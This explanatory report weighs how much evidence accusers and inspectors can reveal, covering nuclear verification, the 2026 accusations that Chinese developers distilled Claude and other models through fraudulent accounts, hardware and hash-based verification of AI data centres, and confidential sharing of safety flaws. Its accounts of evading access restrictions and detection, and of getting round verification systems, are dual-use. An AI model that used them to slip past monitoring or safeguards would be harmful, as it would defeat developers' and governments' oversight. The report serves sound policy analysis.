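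Carnegie and Carson propose using an international body that can keep secrets. The accuser shows its evidence to a few vetted officials there, who store it securely, check it and publish only their conclusion. The body needs a reputation for impartiality, since governments must accept its verdict without seeing the proof. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia worked somewhat like this. The United States withheld intelligence from it at first, but shared more after the tribunal adopted rules to protect confidential material. That intelligence helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian leader.

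### The evidence from nuclear cases

The 2019 article tests the theory on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Carnegie and Carson collected data on when states disclosed intelligence to the agency and examined every known case of nuclear proliferation. They found that states shared more intelligence after the agency got better at protecting secrets, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

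The finding about sharing is the more convincing of the two because it follows directly from the theory. A fall in suspected facilities could mean that states built fewer or hid them better. The agency also gained wider inspection rights in the late 1990s, and their effect is hard to separate from that of better secrecy.

A trusted body does not remove the accuser's influence either. Carnegie and Carson point out that states can still choose which violations to report, so a powerful state can direct the body's attention towards its enemies and away from its friends. Leaks are another danger, although officials the pair interviewed said leaks were rare. After somebody leaked a graph to the Associated Press in 2012, the Carnegie Endowment (2012), an American think tank, warned that the agency would lose credibility if it failed to check and protect the information that outsiders gave it. In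 *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both the agencies that give it and the bodies that receive it, but considers it critical to verifying arms control agreements.

Some evidence exposes no secret method. *Investigating the allegations of Indian nuclear test preparations in the Rajasthan Desert* describes how researchers examined the 1995 accusation against India using commercial satellite images, news reports and published scientific papers. They treated the case as practice for future disputes under a nuclear test ban, and their findings included the exact location of the crater from India's 1974 test. An accuser who can cite such evidence reveals much less about how it detects violations, though commercial images at the time showed far less than a spy satellite could.

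### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

In AI, the disclosure dilemma has come up mainly over distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains another model to give similar answers. Many developers distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distilling a rival's model weakens structured access, because a customer who never gets the weights can still copy some of the model's abilities.

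American companies made a series of accusations in 2026. In a memo to a House of Representatives committee on China on 12 February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models. OpenAI said it had detected new methods meant to evade its defences (Taipei Times, 2026) and had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing ways round its access restrictions (Seetharaman and Arámburo).

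Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. By April, all the major American AI companies had made such accusations, according to Mahmood's written testimony to the House committee.

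In a June letter, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest known campaign against it to extract Claude's capabilities (AsiaOne, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). It alleged that they extracted 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said the allegations reflected anxiety about losing technological dominance and were meant to hold China back (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when that article was published.

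The American government joined in by September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, according to Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The same month, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*, Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns and attributed 151 million of them, between May and July, to Alibaba. Seven laboratories were involved, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

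### What Anthropic published and what it withheld

In a February post, Anthropic named the developers it accused, gave the number of exchanges and listed the abilities each developer had tried to copy. It also described the general kinds of evidence it had, such as network addresses and information attached to requests. Anthropic said some of this information matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted its published product plans.

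The post did not include the underlying records, so a reader cannot see which addresses matched, which employees Anthropic identified or how much suspicious activity triggers an investigation. Anthropic gave technical indicators only to other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. Of the five levels of detail, it disclosed the existence of its detection systems and some of their design, but withheld the settings.

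Anthropic had good reason to expect the accused to adapt. When it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax could presumably respond just as fast to a published list of warning signs. Anthropic had also caught the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so Anthropic could watch the whole process. It probably would have lost that ability if it had accused MiniMax earlier.

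The February post does not seem to have ruined Anthropic's detection, since the company later reported much larger campaigns. But the September figures would not include any developer that learned from the post and escaped notice. Anthropic also reported in September that the methods used against it had become more sophisticated in recent months. The post may have contributed to this, but distillers also learn whenever the company closes their accounts. As with India, nobody can tell how much the disclosure helped.

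### Beijing's reply

China's foreign ministry called the September advisory unfounded and a smear. The commerce ministry replied at greater length on 9 September, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. It described distillation as a common and neutral technique, said some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models, and accused Washington of double standards. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, but said China was willing to discuss AI risks in the official dialogue.

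The ministry disputed partly the facts and partly whether the conduct was wrong, and better evidence could help only with the facts. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method, and Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. The stronger part of Anthropic's complaint is that the developers used fraudulent accounts to get round its terms of service and its ban on commercial access from China. Xinhua's report of the ministry's reply does not mention these accounts. Distilling a Chinese model whose developer has published the weights, if the licence allows it, is also different from using a false name to get into a closed service.

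The ministry has better reason to doubt the accusers' motives. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accused, and Anthropic argued in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for chip export controls, which it has long supported. Just Security wrote that OpenAI's memo corroborated the pattern Anthropic described. That helps, but both companies have similar interests. The government's advisory may not be fully independent either, because Anthropic had already given its indicators to the authorities.

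Carnegie and Carson's theory predicts this kind of result. An accusation without the underlying records was enough for American officials, who were inclined to believe it and could see more of the evidence. But without those records, Beijing could easily dismiss the accusation, and other governments had to decide whom to trust.

Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that exposing violations can also weaken a rule by showing how often states break it. If every large American company says that Chinese developers distil its models, developers elsewhere may conclude that the practice is normal and that they will fall behind without it.

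### How much evidence to show

An international body could in principle examine Anthropic's records and tell both governments whether the records implicate the accused companies. No body exists for this purpose, and distillation would be a hard case for one. An official at one international organisation told Carnegie and Carson that its members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems. The members still used those systems because the systems kept the information from everybody else. That protection would be of little use to Anthropic, since the accused companies are Chinese and China is among the states best able to break in.

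Without such a body, an accuser has to decide whether the extra persuasion is worth the loss of a detection method. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company catches 80 per cent of covert campaigns and would catch only 30 per cent after publishing its full evidence. If each undetected campaign does 10 units of harm, publication adds an expected 0.5 × 10 = 5 units of harm for every later campaign. Suppose also that full evidence would raise the chance of a foreign government acting against the distillers from 20 to 60 per cent, and that such action is worth 50 units. The expected benefit is then 0.4 × 50 = 20 units, so the company should publish only if it expects fewer than four more campaigns before the method stops working anyway.

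Old evidence is therefore the best kind to publish in full. A company that has replaced a detection method loses little by explaining how the old one caught somebody, as long as the explanation does not also reveal the new one. It has more to lose by explaining a method it still uses. Anthropic described five campaigns in its September report alone, so even a method that will work for only a few more months could be more valuable to the company than a stronger case against Alibaba.

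## Sharing a safeguard while withholding its details

A government can share the idea behind a safeguard with a rival without handing over the device that implements it. It can also prove that it is keeping a promise without revealing the secret the promise concerns. Nuclear powers have tried both, and researchers now hope to make such proofs work for AI data centres.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

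A permissive action link is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents it from exploding until somebody enters a code. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. They guarded against thieves, rogue officers and allies who might act alone.

American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have locks too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could kill millions of Americans. In December 1962, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, discussed the idea in a speech at an arms control symposium in Michigan. American scientists reportedly also raised it with Soviet colleagues at unofficial meetings. The Americans explained what the locks did and why a nuclear power would want them, but withheld the circuit designs, the codes and how the lock fitted into the warhead.

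This disclosure passes the bypass test easily, because knowing that a weapon needs a code does not supply the code. That knowledge was also enough for a competent Soviet engineer to start designing a lock. The Soviet Union did later fit locks to its weapons, but it is hard to say how much American hints contributed, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to control their officers tightly.

### China and Pakistan

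In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that whether states share this kind of technology depends on how complex it is and how much contact their scientists have already had. A general description is enough to pass on a simple device, but a complex device also requires practical know-how that is hard to write down. Experts from both countries then have to work together, which is difficult if they have never met.

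By the 1990s, American locks had become much more complex. Engineers had built them deep into the warhead, so explaining how they worked would have revealed something about the warhead too. When China asked for help with locks, the Clinton administration refused for fear of revealing weapon designs. American and Chinese weapons laboratories had begun to cooperate on guarding nuclear material, but this work ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead secrets.

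Pakistan became a concern after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan protect its arsenal, with aid such as helicopters, night-vision goggles and training, but had not supplied the locks. American lawyers saw obstacles in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and some officials worried that supplying the locks might encourage Pakistan to rely more on its weapons, much as RAND worries that safer AI may encourage bolder use.

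Pakistan had doubts too, because its officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden "kill switch" with which Washington could disable their weapons. An assurance from Washington could hardly settle the matter, because a country that receives a finished device cannot easily prove that it has no hidden function. If the country receives only the idea, it can build the device itself. Pakistan said it had developed its own locks.

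Ding's account fits these cases, but there are few of them and they differ in several ways at once. By the time China asked, the technology had become more complex, and American and Chinese weapons scientists had only a short history of contact. It is hard to tell which mattered more, or whether the Americans simply feared a Soviet accident more than a Chinese one.

Contact between American and Chinese nuclear specialists is limited again. The two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) reported that strategic competition had since derailed official engagement. Experts still met there in July 2026. If Ding is right, the two countries can already share simple safeguards in the AI talks, such as requiring two people to approve access to model weights. Anything that needs engineers from both countries to work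 together will take longer.

### Inspections that reveal too much

A rival may want proof of compliance as well as advice. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the need for this proof often prevents an agreement. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their government attack or outcompete the country they are inspecting. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

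In their model, one state promises not to build a weapon and the other monitors it. Leaving out the model's discount for future payoffs, the first state will keep its promise if

(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a state's secret programme succeeds in a given period, *G* is what the state would gain from success and *k* is the cost of the attempt. The deal collapses if the programme succeeds, because the new weapon is then obvious, or if monitors catch the programme first, which happens with probability *τ*. *S* is what the cheating state loses when the deal collapses.

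Suppose, using invented numbers, that *λ* is 20 per cent, *G* is 100, *k* is 2 and *S* is 30. Cheating doesn't pay if monitors would catch an unfinished programme at least half the time. But above some detection rate, the monitoring state learns so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If that upper limit is 40 per cent, no level of inspection works. If a cleverer method of inspection raises it to 70 per cent, the two states can agree on any detection rate from 50 to 70 per cent.

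Coe and Vaynman compare this theory with several negotiations:

| Weapons and period | What inspectors might have exposed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1920s and 1930s | Nothing, because spies and newspapers could watch the shipyards | Limits without inspections |
| Armies and air forces, same period | How low Britain's stocks of war material had fallen | No agreement |
| Iraq's weapons programmes, 1990–2003 | How Saddam Hussein protected himself | No agreement, then war |
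| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | Details of permitted missiles and American stealth technology | No agreement |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1985–87 | Much less, under narrower inspections | A treaty banning the missiles |

Iraq had some reason to fear that weapons inspections would endanger Saddam Hussein. The office that had hidden its weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996, but senior American officials took its obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons. A delegate who refuses to describe a safeguard should therefore give a reason, because the other side may otherwise assume a more damaging one.

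Coe and Vaynman chose cases from different periods, involving different types of weapons. These cases show that the trade-off can prevent a deal, but there are too few of them to establish how often it does.

One remedy is an outside monitor that reports only its verdict, like the body Carnegie and Carson propose. But Iraq had good reason to fear that American spies would infiltrate any such body.

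### Information barriers

Another remedy is a machine that measures a secret object but shows only the answer to an agreed question. To check the ban on intermediate-range missiles, the Americans devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was banned, without revealing the technical details of other missiles made there.

Warheads are harder to check than missiles. Past treaties mostly limited bombers, submarines and missiles, which inspectors can count. According to the physicist Alexander Glaser, cited in Princeton Alumni Weekly, negotiators had avoided verifying warheads partly because doing so might expose classified information. A detailed measurement of a warhead's radiation, for example, can reveal a good deal about its design.

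An information barrier keeps that measurement inside a closed box:

1. The host, the country that owns the warhead, places it in front of a radiation detector.
2. The detector sends its measurement to a computer inside the box.
3. The computer compares the measurement with an agreed standard, such as a minimum amount of plutonium, or with a stored measurement of a genuine warhead.
4. A green light comes on for a pass or a red one for a failure, and the computer deletes the measurement.

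The host must be sure that the box does not leak secrets, and the inspector must be sure that nobody has rigged the green light. These needs conflict because the best way to check the box is to take it apart after use, but the host will not want an inspector handling electronics that have just measured a warhead. If the host keeps the box instead, the inspector cannot be sure that the host has not tampered with it.

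In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, the computer scientist Boaz Barak and the physicist Robert Goldston argued that these barriers make inspection systems much more complex and may reduce confidence in the result. Britain and Norway have built a prototype, showing that two countries can design such a box together. But they are allies, and no treaty has yet used an information barrier to check warheads.

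### Proving that two warheads match

Glaser, Barak and Goldston looked for a method that would never record the secret. They found it in cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) trace the idea to work by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff in the 1980s.

For example, a host has two closed cups of 30 marbles each and wants to show an inspector that they hold the same number without revealing it. The host secretly prepares two bags of 70 marbles each. The inspector chooses which bag to empty into which cup, then counts the marbles in both cups. Each cup now holds 100, so the inspector knows the cups started equal but cannot work out that they held 30.

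If the cups really held 30 and 40, a cheating host would prepare bags of 70 and 60 and hope that each went into the right cup. The inspector would swap the bags half the time, and then neither cup would hold 100. A host who cheats in five rounds, with new bags each time, has a 1 in 32 chance of going undetected.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) applies this to warheads. The inspector needs a reference warhead that is almost certainly genuine, perhaps one chosen at random from a deployed missile. The host then has to show that another warhead matches it:

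1. The host secretly preloads two sets of bubble detectors, in which passing neutrons leave tiny bubbles. The preloaded bubbles form a "negative" of the image that a genuine warhead should produce.
2. The inspector chooses at random which set to use with the reference warhead and which to use with the warhead under test.
3. A beam of neutrons passes through each warhead into its detectors and adds more bubbles.
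4. The inspector counts the bubbles. If the warheads match and the host has been honest, the negative cancels out the image and every detector has about the same total.

In simulations that Glaser and Goldston (2015) presented at Los Alamos, the total was 5,000 bubbles. Suppose that neutrons passing through one part of a genuine warhead would leave 1,200 bubbles in the detector for that part. The host preloads that detector with 3,800. A fake that produced 1,500 bubbles there would bring the total to 5,300. The excess of 300 is well above the random variation of about 70 expected in a count that size. Glaser and Goldston gave the inspector's confidence as 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five.

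The method protects the host's secret only if the objects match, so even an honest host who placed a warhead slightly out of position would leave part of an image on the detectors. The method also can't show that either object is real, only that the two are alike, so if the reference warhead is a fake, an identical fake will pass.

The 2014 paper relied on calculations. Philippe and colleagues later tested the approach in the laboratory, using metal cubes instead of warheads. Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reported that they could compare objects without revealing sensitive information. According to the American Physical Society's *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, little else had happened by 2015, partly because no negotiation needed the method yet.

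### Proving what an AI data centre has done

An AI agreement would raise similar problems. A government might want to know that a rival tested a model before releasing it, or that a data centre was not secretly training another. The rival would want to prove this without exposing its model weights, data or code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' job into checking that the declared work was what the developer said it was, and checking that no undeclared work took place in known or hidden data centres.

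Most proposals use a hash, a short number calculated from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. A developer can therefore hand over the hash of its model weights today and prove next year that it still has the same model, without showing the weights.

The inspector still needs to know that somebody calculated the hash from the right model. A secure enclave can help. It is a protected part of a chip that runs a program without interference from the machine's owner and can produce a signed record of what ran. One enclave could record the hash of a model during a safety test, and another could confirm that the released model has the same hash. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that this would take one to four years to develop, and left open whether existing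 chips could be made secure enough.

Enclaves are already on sale in chips such as Nvidia's H100, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found in April that they suited small checks on a single chip better than a whole training run, which uses thousands of chips. Checking a finished model is therefore closer to practical use than checking how a developer made it.

Zero-knowledge proofs could also show that a particular model produced a particular answer. They would not require anyone to trust the chip, because a false claim would fail the mathematical check, but they need a lot of computing. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) treats this as the main problem for hardware designers to solve, and notes that checks requiring less computing offer only statistical confidence. That may be enough for a treaty, since the warhead method provides nothing stronger.

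### A gateway that sends only hashes

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring a whole data centre from its edge. All traffic in and out would pass through a gateway, which would hash it and send only the hashes to the inspector. The owner would keep the traffic itself. Later the inspector would pick some hashes at random, and the owner would have to send the matching data to a secure facility, where computers would repeat the declared work and check that it produced the same results.

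The inspector doesn't need to check much. If a fraction *p* of the records are false, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one record in a thousand is false, an inspector who checks 3,200 records at random will find a false one about 96 per cent of the time, whether the data centre has produced a million records or a trillion. Only the inspector's selection of records has to stay secret, as with random checks on smugglers.

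The two sides also have to agree on the gateway. The owner may fear that it sends the inspector more than hashes, and the inspector may fear that the owner has altered it. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting passive splitters on the optical cables. These divide the light without processing it, so each side gets its own copy of the traffic and can check the other's equipment.

Some steps need random numbers, which either side might try to manipulate. Each side would therefore commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway would combine the two. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

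So far, Cankaya and colleagues have tested only a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Speed is probably not the main obstacle, since other engineers have built devices that clean up network traffic at that rate. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

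They acknowledge the larger gaps. The gateway cannot rule out every hidden signal in ordinary-looking traffic, and it is useless if the data centre has another connection to the outside world, so somebody would also have to watch the building. The secure facility also poses a difficulty, because its computers must handle the owner's real data and report only whether the data match. That makes it a very large information barrier, and the owner will want to know that it does not leak.

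### Trusting the device

Any method that relies on a chip is only as trustworthy as the chip. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to confirm that nobody has tampered with a chip during design or production, and finds that none is sufficient alone. An enclave made by Nvidia would also require China to trust a company that has to obey American law. Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about hidden functions in its chips, and their suspicion is much like Pakistan's fear of a kill switch. Washington would presumably be just as suspicious of an enclave made by Huawei.

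Goldston told the American Physical Society that there was a good case for developing a warhead inspection system jointly, so that each side would know what the equipment should look like when it arrived. He thought this would be easier if the system was fairly simple. Joint development could also work for an AI verification device that met Kerckhoffs's principle, and delegates could discuss its design without describing the security of any real data centre.

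How much an owner must trust the device also depends on what it might leak. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, points out that a scheme suitable for data on road traffic could be impractical for state secrets. A company that has already published a model's weights risks little if the inspection equipment leaks them. For an unreleased model with strong hacking capabilities, even a small chance of a leak might be unacceptable.

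Research on these devices grew in 2026. In May, more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on how outsiders could check AI systems without unrestricted access to them (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). In August, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described a small group of engineers working on technology for monitoring data centres. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab* expected to release its first hardware design profile late in the year, with proof-of-concept systems to follow. Chinese scholars joined Ding and others in writing *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), which was published on 24 November and draws on past cooperation between the two countries.

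No government could yet rely on this equipment to enforce a treaty. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. They think whistleblower protections and staff interviews would need much less preparation, though nobody knows how well either would work against a state that wanted to cheat.

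A treaty that paused AI training today would probably mean shutting down data centres, according to a survey by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert (*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, 2026). Inspectors and satellites can confirm that a data centre is switched off, but letting it run again for permitted work would require a way to see what the chips are doing.

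## Sharing details with a restricted group

Some defenders need more than a general description or a proof. A company that screens DNA orders cannot repair its software until it knows what the software misses, which an attacker would also like to know. Swire's model calls this the "information sharing" case, where a disclosure greatly helps both attackers and defenders. DNA companies, Microsoft and the leading American AI developers have all tried to limit such disclosures to defenders.

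### A flaw in DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has asked for something dangerous. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and 11 colleagues reported in the journal *Science* that AI-designed versions of harmful proteins could get past this software. They had found the flaw two years earlier and told people about it in stages.

Wittmann and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, first went to people who could confirm the problem. In autumn 2023, they approached the leaders of two large DNA makers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, according to Microsoft Research's *The Paraphrase Project*. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) puts the number of companies at four. Horvitz also showed a short paper to a few trusted contacts, some in government. In a Microsoft Research podcast, he recalled that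 a biosecurity official at the White House science office had called the flaw the first "zero day" for AI and biosecurity, a weakness that defenders have had no time to fix. A National Security Council official told him he probably shouldn't distribute the paper.

The researchers modelled the repair effort on the emergency response teams used in computer security. Such a team brings together the people who understand a flaw and the people who can fix it, and keeps the flaw confidential until it is fixed. Wittmann said the main screening tools had a first repair within a week or two. That repair covered only one toxin, so the group spent months testing repairs on a wider range of proteins.

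Around July 2024, the group told members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium about the flaw and, at the same time, where to get the updated software. The consortium is an industry body that now has more than 40 members in 10 countries.

The size of the group matters because any member can leak. If each of *n* members has an independent chance *q* of leaking, the chance that at least one does is

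1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each member has a 2 per cent chance of leaking the details, an invented figure, a group of 5 has about a 10 per cent chance of a leak and a group of 40 has a 55 per cent chance. Telling the whole industry was much safer once the repair was ready.

The repair was incomplete. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a preliminary version of the paper released in December 2024, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported that the updated tools caught an average of 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work like the original proteins. Those likelihoods were computer predictions, and nobody made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. The figure will also go out of date. James Diggans of Twist pointed out in the podcast that the study's design tools were already two years old, and said he would like such a study repeated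 every six months.

### Tiered access to the withheld material

Deciding what to publish took much longer than fixing the software. Wittmann said the group wrote the paper within a month, expanded it within two, and then spent at least a year and a half working out how to release it. Some experts told the group never to share such information, while others said nobody could build defences without it. According to The Tech, *Science* rejected the first submission because it was too vague for other scientists to reproduce the work.

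The solution was tiered access, which means giving more sensitive information only to applicants who pass stricter checks. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, runs the scheme:

1. The researchers asked whether publishing each item would make harm easier than it already was. If not, they published it. Much of what they had left out of the preliminary version went back into the paper.
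2. They sorted the remaining material into three tiers: the protein designs, the designs together with a record of which ones the software caught, and the computer code.
3. An applicant tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request.
4. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality.
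5. Unsuccessful applicants receive the reasons and can reply.

The scheme is meant to last indefinitely. Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that IBBIS can release material when the danger has passed and that another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft has given IBBIS an endowment to pay for the work.

Asking what each item adds to the risk is the same idea as comparing *p*₁ with *p*₀, and it let the researchers publish more than a blanket rule would have. Giving reasons for a refusal is fair to honest scientists, but it may also show a dishonest applicant how to write a better application. IBBIS also cannot recall a file once it has sent it. It could reduce that risk by using structured access for some requests, which would keep the designs on its own machines. An approved company would submit its screening software for testing and get back a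 score. The company would learn from the score that its software had a problem, but might not learn enough to fix it.

Other flaws have needed similar treatment. In *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi describe a consortium that has already taken part in several coordinated responses and is setting up a permanent working group. They note that a weakness in one screening tool tends to appear in others. Several companies may therefore have to finish repairs before anyone can safely publish, and a leak from one could endanger the rest.

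### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft usually releases security patches on one Tuesday each month. Attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, and many customers take days or weeks to install it. Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program has warned security companies about flaws in advance so their products can block attacks until customers install the patches.

Microsoft gave most members 24 hours' warning in 2025, and a smaller vetted group could get up to two weeks, according to The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025). Microsoft sometimes included proof-of-concept code, which shows that a flaw can be exploited. Security companies use this code to test their defences, but it would also save an attacker much of the work.

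In July 2025, hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. They broke into more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025).

The attackers knew about the flaws before Microsoft released a patch. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the first attempts to 7 July or earlier and names two Chinese state groups among the attackers. ProPublica dates the patch to 8 July.

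Nobody has publicly shown how the attackers found out. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* reported that Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro said members had received warnings on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and that a leak by one of them was the most likely explanation. Reuters' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* also reported that several experts suspected a leak. Microsoft investigated but published no findings, and its spokesman said only that there were "multiple working theories on the cause".

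The timing is consistent with a leak but doesn't prove there was one. SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak* says the original flaw became known in May, so the attackers had weeks to discover it themselves or steal the details from somebody else. If a member did leak, the details more likely came from one of the earlier warnings than from the last, which would have given the attackers less than a day to prepare.

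The programme had certainly leaked before. In 2012, Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, after determining that it had broken its confidentiality agreement, according to Microsoft's *MAPP Update*. In 2021, Microsoft suspected at least two other Chinese members of leaking details of flaws in its Exchange email software before a worldwide hacking campaign. Neither that suspicion nor the SharePoint one has been confirmed.

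### China's reporting rule

A member can also pass on a warning because the law requires it. Since September 2021, Chinese regulations have required companies to report software flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. Signing a confidentiality agreement with Microsoft doesn't remove that duty, so even an honest member might have to break its promise.

It is less clear whom the rule binds. The regulations place the 48-hour duty on the maker of the affected product and only encourage others to report, although Claims Journal describes the rule as covering any company or researcher who identifies a flaw. A Chinese security company that hears about a flaw in SharePoint may therefore have no strict duty to report it, but it would have good reason to, since it depends on the government's goodwill. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne,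 said Chinese members "have to respond to incentives from the government".

In July 2025, Microsoft stopped giving proof-of-concept code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. It said these members would instead get a general written description at the same time as the patch. Under the programme's current rules, these members get general information six hours before the patch, while other members can get 24 hours' or five days' notice. A few companies that help test Microsoft's guidance join by invitation. Applicants must say whether they have any duty to report flaws to somebody else.

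The shorter notice largely removes the legal conflict. A company with two weeks' notice and a 48-hour reporting deadline would have to tell the government at least 12 days before the patch. With six hours' notice, the deadline would fall 42 hours after the patch. The company could still report the flaw at once, but it would have much less to pass on, and the government would have only a few hours to use the information before the patch.

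Microsoft could also make this change without proving that anyone had leaked, because the limits depend on a country's law and not on a member's conduct. But the limits leave honest Chinese security companies less time to protect their customers, some of whom use Microsoft software. Adam Kozy, a consultant on Chinese cybersecurity, told The Wire China that having Chinese members was still useful because it gave the United States a better view of what China could do. He also said there seemed to have been little oversight of which members behaved responsibly.

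### The Frontier Model Forum

AI companies have a newer arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit organisation, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities**, such as a way to get round a model's safeguards.
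- **Threats**, such as attempts to break into a company's systems or manipulate its models.
- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities that could cause harm on a large scale.

AI companies have much the same reason to share as DNA companies, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. But a company that reports a dangerous capability also tells its competitors how advanced its model is. If the group included a rival state, the company would unintentionally disclose its model's capabilities to that state too.

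Little is public about how members have used the agreement. The best-known use is against distillation, which American companies accuse several Chinese developers of doing. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect it. A developer that loses its accounts at one company can open new ones at another, so each company benefits from knowing what the others have seen.

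Bloomberg also reported that the companies were sharing less than they could because they were unsure what competition law allowed. Regulators worry when competitors exchange information in private, and companies that agree to refuse certain customers could look like a cartel. There is no public evidence that the exchange has stopped a distillation campaign, though the companies would have good reason to keep a success quiet.

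### Who checks members, and what happens after a leak

| | IBBIS | Microsoft's programme | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on access | A committee of biosecurity experts | Microsoft | The Forum and its member companies |
| What a leak could cost | Help for somebody trying to get past DNA screening | Attacks on customers who have no patch yet | Attacks on several companies' models, or loss of a way to detect distillation |
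| How long the leaked details stay useful | Until screening tools improve, perhaps years | Mostly until customers install the patch | From hours to years, depending on the flaw |
| What the organiser can withdraw | Future access | Future warnings | Future exchanges |

None of these groups can take back what a member already knows. This matters least for Microsoft, because its secrets lose much of their value within weeks and a member that loses access soon has nothing current to leak. Someone who obtained the DNA designs could keep them for years, so IBBIS has more reason to be careful about whom it admits.

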